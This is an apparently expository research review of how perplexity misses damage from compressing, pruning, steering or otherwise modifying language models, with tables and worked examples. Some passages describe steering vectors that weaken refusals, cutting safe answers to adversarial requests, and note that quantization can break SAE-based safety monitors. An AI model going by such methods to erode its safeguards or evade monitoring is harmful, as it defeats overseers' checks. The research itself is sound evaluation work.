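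Dutta and colleagues mainly tested chat versions of Llama 2 and Yi, with 6 to 70 billion parameters. They applied six quantization schemes to these models and ran smaller experiments with pruning and with removing the last layers. The table covers three of the quantization schemes on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Each cell gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, then the flip rate.

| Model | Original accuracy | 8-bit, LLM.int8() | 4-bit, GPTQ | 4-bit, bitsandbytes |
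|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 47.21% | −0.30 / 4.15% | −0.58 / 8.26% | −1.51 / 10.65% |
| Llama 2 13B | 53.54% | −0.10 / 3.35% | −0.14 / 6.49% | −1.31 / 8.09% |
| Llama 2 70B | 63.17% | −0.55 / 3.32% | −0.45 / 4.26% | −0.78 / 5.65% |
| Yi 6B | 62.95% | 0.00 / 3.62% | −1.53 / 9.36% | −2.07 / 10.90% |
| Yi 34B | 74.89% | 0.05 / 2.51% | −1.71 / 7.05% | −1.57 / 7.44% |

These rates exclude changes from one wrong answer to another, which would raise the MMLU figures by about 43%. A scheme that stored weights in 8 bits and did not quantize activations flipped at most 1.4% of MMLU answers, so compression does not have to cause many flips. Flips were more common on GSM8K, which consists of math problems that take several steps to solve. An 8-bit version of Cohere's Command R+ had the same accuracy on GSM8K as the original, 69.5%, but 12.4% of the answers flipped.

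KL divergence tracked the flips closely. Across the combinations of model and scheme, the two had a rank correlation of 0.981 on MMLU.

Perplexity, like accuracy, can hide changes that cancel out. Dutta and colleagues plotted how four compression schemes changed the log probability of each token of WikiText-2 in Llama 2 13B. The increases and decreases were roughly symmetric around zero, so they largely cancelled in the average. When the researchers also added random noise to a model's log probabilities, perplexity stayed at 5.70 at every noise level, while the share of tokens the model would have predicted correctly fell from 61.3% to 21.5%.

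The noise experiment overstates the case. Noisy probabilities no longer add up to one, so they have to be rescaled before anyone can compute a proper perplexity from them. If $\varepsilon_v$ is the noise added to the log probability of token $v$, and $y$ is the token that actually comes next, the loss then changes by

$$\Delta L = -\varepsilon_y + \ln \sum_v p(v)\,e^{\varepsilon_v}$$

When the noise is random, the first term averages to zero, and the second averages to the mean KL divergence between the original and noisy models. The paper reports that divergence as 0.20 nats for the weakest noise and 5.67 for the strongest, so perplexity should have risen to about 7 and over 1,600, respectively. The constant perplexity of 5.70 probably comes from averaging the noisy values without rescaling. Symmetric changes can still largely cancel, but random noise raises perplexity, and the increase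 grows with the KL divergence.

### Whether flips matter

Gains and losses nearly balance, which is odd because a four-option question has three ways to become wrong and only one to become right. Dutta and colleagues explain this with the margin, the difference in probability between a model's first and second choices. In Llama 2 70B, the margin averaged 0.76 on questions the model got right and 0.43 on those it got wrong. Answers with small margins changed most often, so the 4-bit model changed 13.2% of the wrong answers but only 5.0% of the right ones. About half of the changed wrong answers became right, so 2.4% of all answers went from wrong to right and 3.2% went from right to wrong.

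This supports the main defence of compression, that flips happen mostly where the original model gave its top options nearly equal probabilities. If a model gives two options probabilities of 0.36 and 0.34, rewording the question might also have reversed its choice. Such flips still matter to someone who needs the new model to reproduce the old one's outputs, though not to someone who cares only about the average score. Dutta and colleagues describe flips as a warning sign that may not lead to visible damage.

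Their evidence of visible damage is mixed. GPT-4 graded the models' answers in two-turn conversations, and Llama 2 70B's score fell from 7.43 to 7.02 at 4 bits, but the 13B model's score rose from 6.52 to 6.81. They attribute such increases to noise in the grading, which would also make the decrease less certain. They did find clear errors when they read the 70B model's answers. For example, the 4-bit model listed a book from 1954 when asked to include only books published after 1980.

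The original model's low confidence in an answer does not explain the loss of facts very well. Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, rounded the activations entering every linear layer of four models to 4 bits and asked 2,000 factual questions without supplying any documents. Even at the best settings, each model lost 139 to 164 correct answers and gained only 44 to 58. A model was much more likely to lose an answer if the other three models, before quantization, could not answer the question. After accounting for this, the original model's confidence in the right answer added little to predicting which answers were lost. Among questions with similar confidence, quantization removed 38–56% of the answers that no other model had and 9–12% of those that all three others had. Rare facts may therefore be easy to disrupt even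 when the original model states them confidently.

### Early tests on facts, bias and dialect

Loss of facts was also the main finding of an earlier challenge to perplexity. Jaiswal, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *Compressing LLMs*, pruned and quantized Vicuna, a family of chat models built on the first LLaMA. They report no significant change in perplexity until pruning had removed 45–60% of the weights. But scores on factual questions stayed within 5% of the original only until about 20–25% of the weights were removed, then dropped steeply. Models with half their weights removed still did well when the prompt included a document with the answer, so pruning had mainly damaged the recall of stored facts.

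Part of the mismatch may depend on what counts as a significant change. Jaiswal and colleagues compared the better pruning methods with a crude one that raises perplexity far more, so almost any other increase looks small by comparison. In *Beyond Perplexity*, Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024) tested four pruning methods on Llama 2 13B, and all four significantly raised perplexity once 30% of the weights were removed. The two papers used different models, so their results don't strictly conflict, but perplexity may have been an earlier sign of damage than the first paper suggests.

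Xu and colleagues mainly studied safety. Heavy pruning with the crude method brought toxicity scores close to zero because the output was no longer language. Perplexity rose sharply in the same models, which showed that the lower toxicity scores were not a real improvement. Perplexity was less useful for detecting changes in social bias. The overall bias score changed little under compression, but scores for some groups rose while others fell. With 8-bit quantization, the score for age bias in Llama 2 13B rose by 9.4 points, while the score for combinations of race and gender fell by 1.2.

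Xu and colleagues computed perplexity separately on African American English and on more standard English, using both tweets and books. Compression raised perplexity on both dialects, and the gap between them remained. A model with half its weights pruned still predicted standard English better than the intact model predicted African American English. The texts differ in subject as well as dialect, so the size of the gap is only a rough measure of the effect of dialect. Averaging perplexity over both kinds of text would have hidden the gap.

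### How well perplexity ranks compressed models

Newer results support perplexity as a way to rank similar methods. Sathyanarayanan and Xu compared pairs of quantization settings within each of four models. In 33 of 34 pairs, the setting that raised perplexity more also lost more factual answers. Artificial retrieval tests ranked only 27 of the 34 pairs correctly.

The size of the rise in perplexity was a poorer guide to lost ability. At well-tuned settings, perplexity rose by 6–16%, while scores on the factual tests fell by 10–23% of their original value. In Llama-3.2-3B, perplexity rose 7%, from 7.81 to 8.36, and accuracy on the trivia test fell from 56.2% to 50.3%. Perplexity and accuracy have different units, so their percentage changes need not match, and a reader who takes a 7% rise in perplexity to mean a 7% loss of ability will often underestimate the loss.

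The ranking also depends on the errors being of a similar kind. In one control, Sathyanarayanan and Xu replaced Llama-3.2-3B's rounding errors with Gaussian noise of the same total power. The noise gave nearly the same perplexity as the rounding (8.94 compared with 8.84), but it removed 506 of the model's 777 correct answers, while the rounding removed only 227.

Perplexity can also rank compression methods correctly for one task but not another, and models with similar perplexity increases can differ greatly in what they have lost. In *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), which covers financial tasks, perplexity on Wikipedia text put the methods in the right order for classification but not for questions about numbers, where GPTQ had better perplexity than a rival method, AWQ, but gave worse answers. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) compares small models at very low precision. The unusable ones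 were clear from their perplexity, but of two models whose perplexity rose by about 45%, one had lost twelve times as large a share of rare-word definitions as the other.

In *Half the Experts, All the Code*, Jha (2026) pruned Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B. Both are mixture-of-experts models, in which each token uses only a few of many parallel subnetworks called experts. Jha tried to keep the experts that matter for programming. The table shows Qwen's perplexity on conversations about code and on general ones, and the share of problems it solved in two programming tests.

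| Experts kept | Perplexity, code | Perplexity, general | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5.38 | 5.20 | 89.0% | 77.2% |
| 75% | 5.42 | 5.80 | 89.0% | 75.9% |
| 50% | 5.49 | 12.00 | 89.6% | 72.8% |
| 37.5% | 5.89 | 30.99 | 86.0% | 73.3% |
| 25% | 5.45 | 30.92 | 78.7% | 65.9% |

The model with a quarter of its experts has slightly lower perplexity on code than the one with half of them, but the share of HumanEval+ problems it solves is 11 percentage points lower. Another of Jha's pruned models has lower perplexity than the original, but the share of problems it solves is 58 percentage points lower. The paper has one author and has not been peer-reviewed, but the tests run the generated programs, so the failures don't depend on a judge's opinion.

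### Long chains of reasoning

Reasoning models write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, which gives a compressed model's errors more steps in which to accumulate. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) found that models whose accuracy fell only slightly did not write longer answers, but that very low precision could lengthen answers, especially in smaller models. Models trained to reason by imitating a stronger model withstood quantization better than those trained by reinforcement learning.

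*Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) traces the extra length to a failure to stop. Heavily quantized models often reached the correct answer partway through and then kept reasoning. KL divergence at each token was largest on words that express hesitation or start a new line of reasoning, while mathematical tokens hardly changed. Lowering the scores of 50 such words shortened the reasoning by 12–23%. It also shortened the original models' reasoning by 6–10%, so quantization seems to worsen an existing tendency.

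Perplexity on a fixed text is badly suited to detecting this. Under teacher forcing, the text determines each next step and where the output ends, so a model that would have generated another thousand tokens cannot do so. The affected words also make up a small share of the text, and a model that assigns them higher probability could even score better on passages that contain them.

### Spread-out errors and aimed changes

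Ordinary compression error resembles random noise in its effect on a model's choices, which helps explain why perplexity ranks compression methods as well as it does. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) studied 802 compressed or deliberately disturbed copies of 19 models, checking at each position of a text whether the most probable next token had changed. The paper also calls these changes flips, but they need not affect whether an answer is correct. Where the original model's top two tokens were close, compression narrowed the gap between them about as often as it widened it (the median share of narrowings was 50.4%).

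If errors have no preferred direction, the first term in the formula for $\Delta L$ averages out, and the rise in loss is about equal to the KL divergence. Within one model and one text, the share of top tokens that changed grew roughly as the square root of the KL divergence, so cutting the divergence to a quarter halves the number of changed tokens. Nine kinds of disturbance lay within 5.5% of the same curve. The curve differs between models and texts, and a divergence of 0.01 nats can correspond to between 1.3% and 5.7% changed tokens. For comparisons between reports, Felicio recommends total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. A total variation of 0.03 corresponded to about 3% changed tokens almost everywhere.

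The number of changed tokens does not determine how much pruning harms accuracy. Two pruning methods applied to Gemma-3-4B produced the same divergence on mathematical problems, 0.10 nats, and changed nearly the same share of tokens, but one lowered accuracy by 33.3 percentage points and the other raised it by 4.8.

Compression errors can also be systematic rather than noise-like. When Sathyanarayanan and Xu rounded one layer's activations to 3 bits, the models kept 0.1% of their accuracy at continuing a repeated sequence, compared with 69.5% for errors of the same size with random signs. The rounding had set many small values to zero together, which deleted part of the signal. Rotating the activations before rounding, as many current methods do, spreads the error out and largely prevents this.

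Steering is designed to shift predictions in a coordinated way. A vector for weddings raises the probability of the same kinds of words wherever it acts, so the first term in the formula doesn't necessarily average out. The loss falls where those words are correct and rises elsewhere, so the total depends on the mix of texts in the test. Jha's pruning was similarly targeted. Removing half of Qwen's experts raised perplexity by 2% on code and 131% on general conversation, and a researcher could get almost any figure in between by mixing the two. Perplexity's good record in ranking quantization settings is therefore weak support for using it to choose between steering vectors.

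The defence that flips mostly affect answers about which the model was nearly indifferent may not apply to steering either. Random errors rarely add up enough to overturn a confident answer, but a vector that pushes every refusal in the same direction can change fairly confident ones, and the changes need not cancel out. In Goyal and Daumé's steering experiments, safety on adversarial requests fell in all 20 combinations of model and method. It is less clear whether splicing and ablation act more like random errors or like a push in one direction. In GPT-2 small, SAE reconstructions did more harm than random errors of the same size. Removing three critical neurons can destroy a model that tolerates the removal of hundreds of others.

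Comparing answers item by item also works for interpretability interventions, because it requires no assumption about the shape of the error. Rare facts are probably vulnerable to these interventions too. Sathyanarayanan and Xu found that Gaussian noise removed the same kind of facts as quantization, so an intervention that disturbs activations broadly is likely to affect those facts first.

Compression also matters more directly for interpretability, because researchers often find features in a full-precision model that others then compress and run. In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) ran the same SAE on Gemma-2-2B before and after rounding the model's weights, and counted a feature as surviving if its values before and after had a correlation above 0.9. At 7 bits, perplexity improved by 5.6%, but 18.7% of the active features failed the test. At 6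 bits, perplexity was 4.0% worse and 48.7% failed. All of the failing features kept a correlation of at least 0.5, so rounding weakened the match without eliminating it, which some uses could tolerate. A safety monitor that raises an alarm when a feature passes a fixed threshold might not, so its developer would have to test it on the compressed model.

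## Simplified networks that match on familiar text and differ elsewhere

Before researchers study a simplified network in place of the original, they check that the two make the same predictions. The check usually uses inputs like the training data, so a simplified network can pass it and still differ from the original on other inputs.

### Brackets and computer code

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues looked for such differences in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023). They trained small transformers and simplified their attention heads. A head decides how much information to take from each position by comparing a vector for the current position, the query, with a vector for each position it can draw on, the key. The researchers tried three simplifications:

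- *Dimensionality reduction* keeps only the parts of the keys and queries that lie along a few directions. The directions are those that account for most of the variation in a sample of 1,000 training sequences, and the researchers found them by singular value decomposition (SVD).
- *Clustering* replaces each key and query with the nearest of a small number of typical ones, computed from the same sample.
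- *One-hot attention* makes the head take all its information from the highest-scoring position instead of spreading its attention. It doesn't depend on any sample.

In the first task, a network reads a string of brackets such as "([])[]" and predicts which of 20 bracket types closes next. To do this, it has to find the most recent unclosed opening bracket. The training strings had up to 10 levels of nesting. The networks had two layers with one head each, and the researchers simplified the second head, which finds the matching bracket.

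The original networks were almost perfect on patterns of opening and closing, whether the patterns came from the training data or were new. On strings with deeper nesting, they were right about 75% of the time. When the researchers reduced the keys and queries from 32 dimensions to four, the simplified network made the same prediction as the original nearly 100% of the time on familiar patterns. Its predictions differed considerably on new patterns, which the original handled well. Because the familiar strings were at most 30 tokens long, the researchers included new patterns of similar length to separate the effect of novelty from that of length.

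One-hot attention differed from the original in the other direction. It was slightly more accurate on deeper nesting and matched the original everywhere else. In some of the cases where they differed, the original gave the right bracket the most attention but still answered wrongly because of the attention it gave to others, which one-hot attention removes. This simplification would pass a check that covers only falling accuracy or rising loss, but a researcher who used it to predict the original's mistakes would miss some of them.

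The second task was closer to ordinary language modelling. Networks with four layers and four attention heads per layer learned to predict the next character in about 200,000 Java functions, and the researchers tested them on Java, JavaScript, PHP and Go. They simplified one head at a time and measured how often the simplified network agreed with the original where the original was right. Agreement was consistently higher on Java than on the other languages. The gap was small for spaces and keywords, which depend mostly on nearby characters, and larger for closing brackets and for names that had appeared earlier in the function. When they reduced one head from 64 dimensions to 16, agreement on repeated names was 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the other languages. This head seems to belong to an "induction" mechanism, which copies whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the same text.

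Unfamiliar inputs did not always cause a gap. No gap appeared on Java functions with deeper nesting, perhaps because human-written code contains other clues about which bracket comes next. A test that required networks to use a known verb in new combinations also showed no gap.

Friedman and colleagues mostly measured whether the two networks made the same prediction, so their results don't show how much the loss changed. The results are still a reason for caution about perplexity, because measuring loss only on Java could not have revealed a problem that appears only in Go.

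### Why simplification can remove a rarely used mechanism

SVD ranks directions by how much the activations vary along them in the sample, which may not reflect how much the later layers depend on them. Suppose a network uses one direction all the time, with an average squared value of 1, and a second direction has a value of 3 on one token in 10,000 and zero on the rest. The second direction's average squared value is $9/10{,}000$, or 0.0009, so a researcher who keeps 99.9% of the variation will discard it.

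If a simplified network drops a direction that one token in 10,000 depends on, and the loss on those tokens rises by 5 nats, the average loss rises by only 0.0005 nats. On a different kind of text, where one token in ten depends on the direction, the average loss rises by 0.5 nats and perplexity by 65%. Testing on a larger sample of the original text wouldn't make the average increase any larger, because the share of tokens that depend on the direction would stay the same.

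Some inputs may be missing from the sample altogether. In the bracket task, every cluster centre is an average of keys or queries from strings with at most 10 levels of nesting. Clustering therefore replaces a key at level 14 with one typical of a shallower level, and the network loses the key's original depth.

The errors in the bracket networks fit this explanation. The simplified versions tended to pick a position an even number of steps from the one the original picked, which suggests that they preserved a coarse feature, whether the nesting level was odd or even, but lost some of the finer detail. The coarse feature may be enough for easy, familiar strings. Friedman and colleagues suggest that adding unusual inputs to the sample would close some of the gaps, but simplification could still drop a feature that varies little. They studied small networks and changed one component at a time,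 and they expect that simplifying a whole circuit at once might cause larger differences.

### Removing layer normalization from GPT-2

Researchers can also retrain a network to work without a part that is hard to analyse. In GPT-2 that part is layer normalization, which rescales activations before each attention layer, before each MLP and before the final output:

$$\text{LN}(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{\mathbf{x} - \mu}{\sigma} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

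Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the numbers in $\mathbf{x}$, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are vectors set by training, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Developers add layer normalization because it makes training more stable. Researchers can merge most of the formula into the neighbouring weights, but not the division by $\sigma$, because $\sigma$ varies between activations.

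Dividing by $\sigma$ makes each component's effect depend on all the others. Suppose an attention head adds 6 to the score of the word "door" before the final normalization. If $\sigma$ is 3, the head contributes 2 to the final score. If an unrelated neuron then raises $\sigma$ to 6, the head contributes only 1, although its own output hasn't changed. Many researchers avoid this problem by treating $\sigma$ as a constant, but this only approximates the real model.

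Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, made the approximation exact by changing the model to use a fixed average value in place of $\sigma$. Doing this everywhere at once irreparably damaged GPT-2 Small, so Heimersheim replaced one normalization at a time, first for the MLPs, then for the attention layers, then for the final output, and fine-tuned the model between steps. The first token of a text and the end-of-text marker have a much larger $\sigma$, so Heimersheim used a separate constant for them until the end. The process took about 500 million tokens and two hours on one GPU.

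Fine-tuning makes the result harder to judge, because it changes the model whether or not anything is removed. Heimersheim's best model without normalization, which was fine-tuned on text from OpenWebText, had a loss of 3.000 on that collection, compared with 3.095 for the original GPT-2 Small. A control model with the same fine-tuning and all its normalization intact had a loss of 2.966. Removing normalization therefore raised the loss by 0.034 nats, but fine-tuning lowered it by more.

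In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025), Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They added a training penalty that keeps $\sigma$ similar across positions. The table shows how many nats higher the loss was for the model without normalization than for the original model and for a fine-tuned control. The Pile is more varied than OpenWebText, and its filtered version leaves out passages with tokens that never occurred in a large sample of OpenWebText.

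| Model | OpenWebText, vs original | OpenWebText, vs control | Filtered Pile, vs original | Filtered Pile, vs control | Full Pile, vs control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | −0.021 | 0.067 | 0.086 | 0.065 | 0.034 |
| Medium | −0.050 | 0.025 | 0.096 | 0.063 | 0.083 |
| Large | −0.024 | 0.014 | 0.081 | 0.009 | 0.127 |
| XL | −0.052 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.017 | 127.8 |

The comparison with the control isolates the effect of removing normalization, while the comparison with the original matters to anyone who wants to use the new model in place of GPT-2. In GPT-2 Large, nearly all of the 0.081-nat difference on the filtered Pile came from fine-tuning. Small differences in loss can be meaningful. Heimersheim estimates that GPT-2 Small's loss would rise by about 0.05 nats if it had 93 million parameters instead of 117 million.

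### Three passages that raised the average loss to 130

On the full Pile, GPT-2 XL without normalization had an average loss of 130.2 nats, compared with 10.8 for a uniform guess over the vocabulary. But its median loss was 1.09, close to the original model's 1.01. Baroni and colleagues traced the high average to three of the 10,000 passages, which included a court ruling and source code. The three contain about 3,000 tokens in total, so their loss must have averaged roughly 400,000 nats per token.

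In each passage, the problem began at a tab, a line break or a page break that followed another line break. These tokens or combinations do not occur in OpenWebText, so the model had no training on them while it was adapting to the loss of normalization. A plausible explanation for such extreme values is that division by $\sigma$ normally limits the final scores however large an activation becomes, and without that division the scores can grow indefinitely.

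Averaging exaggerated this failure. The model's probabilities fell far below the floor that the copying theorem assumes, so three passages outweighed the 9,997 normal ones in the average. A researcher who reported only the median would have missed them.

Filtering out unfamiliar tokens also hides these failures. Leaving them out makes sense when measuring how much worse a simplified network predicts ordinary prose, but the most common of these tokens was the tab, which is routine in source code and occurred 4.3 million times in a million passages of the Pile. The failure is rare, since most passages with tabs caused no extreme losses, but it still matters to anyone studying how the model handles code.

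### What else changed in GPT-2

Removing normalization made some analysis easier. One common method estimates how much each attention head contributes directly to the score of the correct token. Its errors averaged 49% of the true effect in the original GPT-2 Small. Without normalization the method is mathematically exact, and its errors were zero. But attribution patching, a fast way to estimate the effect of replacing one activation with another, was no more accurate than before.

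The new models also differ internally. In GPT-2 Medium with normalization, the activation for the first token grows to a length of about 3,600, several times that of other tokens. Without normalization, it stays between about 300 and 500, and the share of attention heads that give the first token at least 30% of their attention falls from 55.3% to 45.3%.

The clearest loss was a mechanism that controls confidence. GPT-2's last MLP contains a few "confidence neurons", which write large vectors that hardly affect which token scores highest. In the original model, these vectors raise $\sigma$, so the final normalization shrinks all the scores and the predictions become less certain. The model without normalization has the same neurons, but its $\sigma$ is fixed, so a researcher who studied only that model would see no effect from removing their contribution and conclude that they do nothing.

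Loss is a poor way to detect this mechanism, even when the mechanism works. Ablating the top three confidence neurons in the original GPT-2 Medium changed the entropy of its predictions by more than 3% but the loss by only 0.1%. Without normalization, GPT-2 Medium was overconfident, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy rose from about 0.02 to 0.034. In GPT-2 XL, the gap rose only from 0.022 to 0.025. Fine-tuning alone also made GPT-2 XL's predictions more certain, so a change in certainty is not always due to the missing normalization.

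There is strong evidence that a model like GPT-2 can predict ordinary text nearly as well without layer normalization, but much less that its other abilities survive. Heimersheim saw no notable difference in the quality of generated text. The modified model scored 29.5% on HellaSwag, compared with 30.0% for the control, but guessing scores 25%, so the test leaves little room to detect damage. Heimersheim also says it is unknown whether findings about the new models would transfer to the original, and Baroni and colleagues advise caution because the internals are similar but not identical.

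A later method removes the normalizations inside the network but keeps the final one. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) reports losses in the same range as those of the fully normalization-free models at all four model sizes. Confidence neurons act through the final normalization, so this method should preserve their mechanism, although the similar losses don't prove that it does.

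### Activations the network never normally produces

GPT-2 XL failed on inputs that were not in its fine-tuning data. An intervention can cause a similar problem on ordinary text if it gives the later layers activations they would never receive in normal use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) calls these activations divergent.

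Swapping parts of two normal activations can produce an abnormal one. Suppose a network's activations have two numbers each and always lie within a circle of radius 1. Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are normal. Taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. Grant and colleagues prove that, among convex shapes, only a box aligned with the axes avoids this problem for every possible swap.

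Grant and colleagues also measured divergence in Llama-based models when using difference-in-means vectors, SAE reconstructions and distributed alignment search (DAS), three common methods. DAS learns which part of an activation to swap between two inputs so that the output changes as a hypothesis predicts. All three methods produced activations that diverged more from the normal distribution than normal activations did from one another in a baseline comparison. Grant and colleagues say that this alone does not make the methods or their conclusions wrong.

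Divergence is harmless for many purposes if it doesn't affect the later layers' outputs. If a layer multiplies its input by a matrix $W$, and $W\mathbf{v} = 0$, then adding $\mathbf{v}$ to the input doesn't change the product. A later layer might also use only the sign of a number, so changing 5 to 2 would make no difference, even if 2 never normally occurs in that context. Whether divergence matters also depends on the claim being made, because a change that cancels out in a layer's total output could still mislead a researcher who is studying the individual weights.

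Grant and colleagues built a small network to show how divergence can mislead. It has three units, which compute the following from an activation $(h_1, h_2, h_3, h_4)$:

$$\begin{aligned} u_1 &= \max(0,\ 0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5) \\ u_2 &= \max(0,\ h_2 - 0.5) \\ u_3 &= \max(0,\ h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4) \end{aligned}$$

If the sum of the units is positive, the network assigns the input to class A. The data contain two activations from class A and two from class B. The intervention adds the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to each class B activation to turn it into a class A activation.

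| Activation | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B after the intervention | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B after the intervention | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both B activations now count as A, as the researcher hoped, but the first does so only because of $u_3$, which is zero for every normal activation. Its result is therefore evidence of a mechanism the network never normally uses, which Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway.

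The same intervention can also have an effect that appears only in some contexts. Suppose a further layer gives class A a score of $u_1 + u_2 + 0.5u_3$, class B a constant 0.25, and class C a score of $u_3 + c - 1$, where $c$ depends on the context. Ties go to A. For the first B activation after the intervention, A and B both score 0.25. If $c$ is 0.5, C scores 0 and the network outputs A, as intended. If $c$ is 0.9, C scores 0.4 and the network outputs C. Without the intervention, C would score −0.1 in that context and the network would output B. Perplexity could reveal this change only if the test text included contexts like the second one. A hidden pathway that always produced the expected output would not affect perplexity.

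### Whether hidden pathways matter in practice

These examples come from tiny networks designed to have the problem, so they show that it is possible but not that it is common. Researchers have disputed the problem's importance since 2023, when Makelov and colleagues argued that methods like DAS can create "interpretability illusions". According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), they argued that a swap can activate a dormant pathway that then causes the expected output. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, answered that even intuitive, desirable explanations can count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition. They attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated the method.

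*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) tested language models with hidden pathways. On one task with a strong natural signal, these pathways accounted for most of the effect in 0.2–7% of DAS's successes in GPT-2 and 47–76% in Qwen2.5-7B. The results show that a method that searches for an effective intervention will often find a shortcut if one is available, but they can't show how often ordinary training creates such shortcuts.

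Grant and colleagues propose training the intervention to stay close to normal activations. If a swap should produce an activation that encodes, say, a plural subject and the past tense, they average normal activations that encode both and use the result as a target. A counterfactual latent (CL) loss then penalises the swapped activation's distance from the target and any difference in direction. Adding a small amount of this penalty to DAS on a 7-billion-parameter model reduced divergence without lowering the method's accuracy.

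They also tried a version of the penalty on artificial data with ten classes. It reduced divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, with accuracy of 99.9%, compared with 99.7% for ordinary DAS. When they trained the intervention on one group of classes and tested it on another with different spacing, the penalty improved accuracy. Divergence during training accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on the new group, which suggests that divergence is worth measuring even when results on the training classes look perfect.

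The penalty reduces both harmless and harmful divergence, and Grant and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot reliably tell the two apart. It also needs normal examples with the right combination of properties, which were rare in the dataset for the large model, so the researchers had to generate more. There may be no suitable examples for steering towards behaviour that a model rarely or never shows.

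Ordinary steering moves an activation in a straight line, but if normal activations lie on a curve, most of that line may pass through places where none occur. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) proposes steering along the curve instead. This requires an accurate description of where normal activations lie, and approximations can be misleading. In the three-unit example, Grant and colleagues suggest moving the altered activation to the nearest mixture of A activations, which switches off the hidden pathway. That mixture, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), is halfway between the two A activations, but its sum is zero, so the network doesn't classify it as A.

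## What the cases share and how to choose measurements

Perplexity clearly revealed the damage when an intervention harmed nearly every prediction, but revealed little or none of it when the damage was limited to particular facts, tasks or situations. The table compares cases from all six kinds of intervention. The one new result is from *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026), which steered four chat models with vectors for seven behaviours, such as flattery and refusal. Raj limited the strength of each vector to keep scores on three multiple-choice tests within 3 percentage points of normal, then ran further tests on the same steered models.

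| Study | What changed | Perplexity or loss | Another test | Same modified model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anders and Bloom | SAE spliced into an early layer of GPT-2 small | Moderate rise on short text | Missing-noun questions: 41.9% → about 0% | Yes |
| Bhalla and colleagues | Steering towards a topic | Output perplexity did not match coherence ratings | Coherence fell at high strength | Yes |
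| Goyal and Daumé | Llama-3.1-8B steered against needless refusals | 3.84 → 3.88 | Safe answers to adversarial requests: 55% → 27% | Yes |
| Raj | Four chat models steered | Up 6.6% on average | Maths problems: down 10.2 points on average | Yes |
| Sprejer and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B steered towards various styles | Not measured | MMLU: 64.1% → 46.3% | No |
| Yang and colleagues | One ROME edit to GPT-2-XL | 68 → 179,838 | LAMBADA: 44.6% → 0% | Yes |
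| Anand | 1,000 shuffled MEMIT edits | 9.80 → 14.65 | MMLU: 62.75% → 28.25% | Yes |
| Qin and colleagues | Seven neurons ablated in Llama-3.3-70B | 5.41 → 3,860,000 | Zero on seven benchmarks | Yes |
| Jha | Three-quarters of Qwen's experts removed | 5.38 → 5.45 on code | HumanEval+: 89.0% → 78.7% | Yes |
| Duan | Gemma-2-2B's weights rounded to 7 bits | Improved by 5.6% | 18.7% of active SAE features no longer matched | Yes |
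| Friedman and colleagues | Simplified attention in a bracket network | Not measured | Nearly full agreement on familiar patterns, much less on new ones | No |
| Baroni and colleagues | Layer normalization removed from GPT-2 XL | 0.052 nats lower on OpenWebText | Average loss of 130 nats on the full Pile | Yes |

The cases can't show how often perplexity is misleading, because researchers are more likely to publish a case in which perplexity disagreed with other tests than one in which all the tests agreed.

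### How the damage is distributed

Whether perplexity detects damage depends largely on where the damage occurs:

- *Broad* damage affects almost every token, as a disabling ROME edit does. Perplexity on a page of text is enough to find it.
- *Rare* damage affects a few facts or tokens. It barely changes the average, but it can appear in a list of the tokens whose loss rose most, or in a test of the facts themselves.
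- *Aimed* damage pushes predictions in a consistent direction, as steering does. Its effect on perplexity depends on how often the test text contains the affected situations.
- *Cumulative* damage grows as the model writes, or as a researcher makes more edits. Finding it takes long generated answers, or a test after each round of edits.
- *Out-of-distribution* damage appears only on inputs unlike the test text, such as tabs for a model that adapted to text without them.

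One intervention can cause several of these. A vector that weakens refusal causes aimed damage, and much of it appears only on adversarial requests.

### Five meanings of "preserved"

A claim that an intervention preserved a model's performance can mean at least five things.

| Claim | Measurement | Cost | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same average prediction | Change in loss on reference text | One pass over the text for each model | Rare damage, changes that cancel, situations absent from the text |
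| Same output distribution | KL divergence or total variation at each position | The same passes, with both models' full probabilities | Rare large changes hidden in the average, situations absent from the text |
| Same answers | Flip rate on a set of questions | Agreed answers, and a run of both models | Changes from one wrong answer to another, questions not asked |
| Same task ability | Accuracy on tasks done as users will do them | Generated answers, and a way to mark them | Flips that cancel, tasks not tested |
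| No change in named behaviours | How often each behaviour occurs on prompts that could bring it out | Prompts and a judge for every behaviour | Behaviours nobody named |

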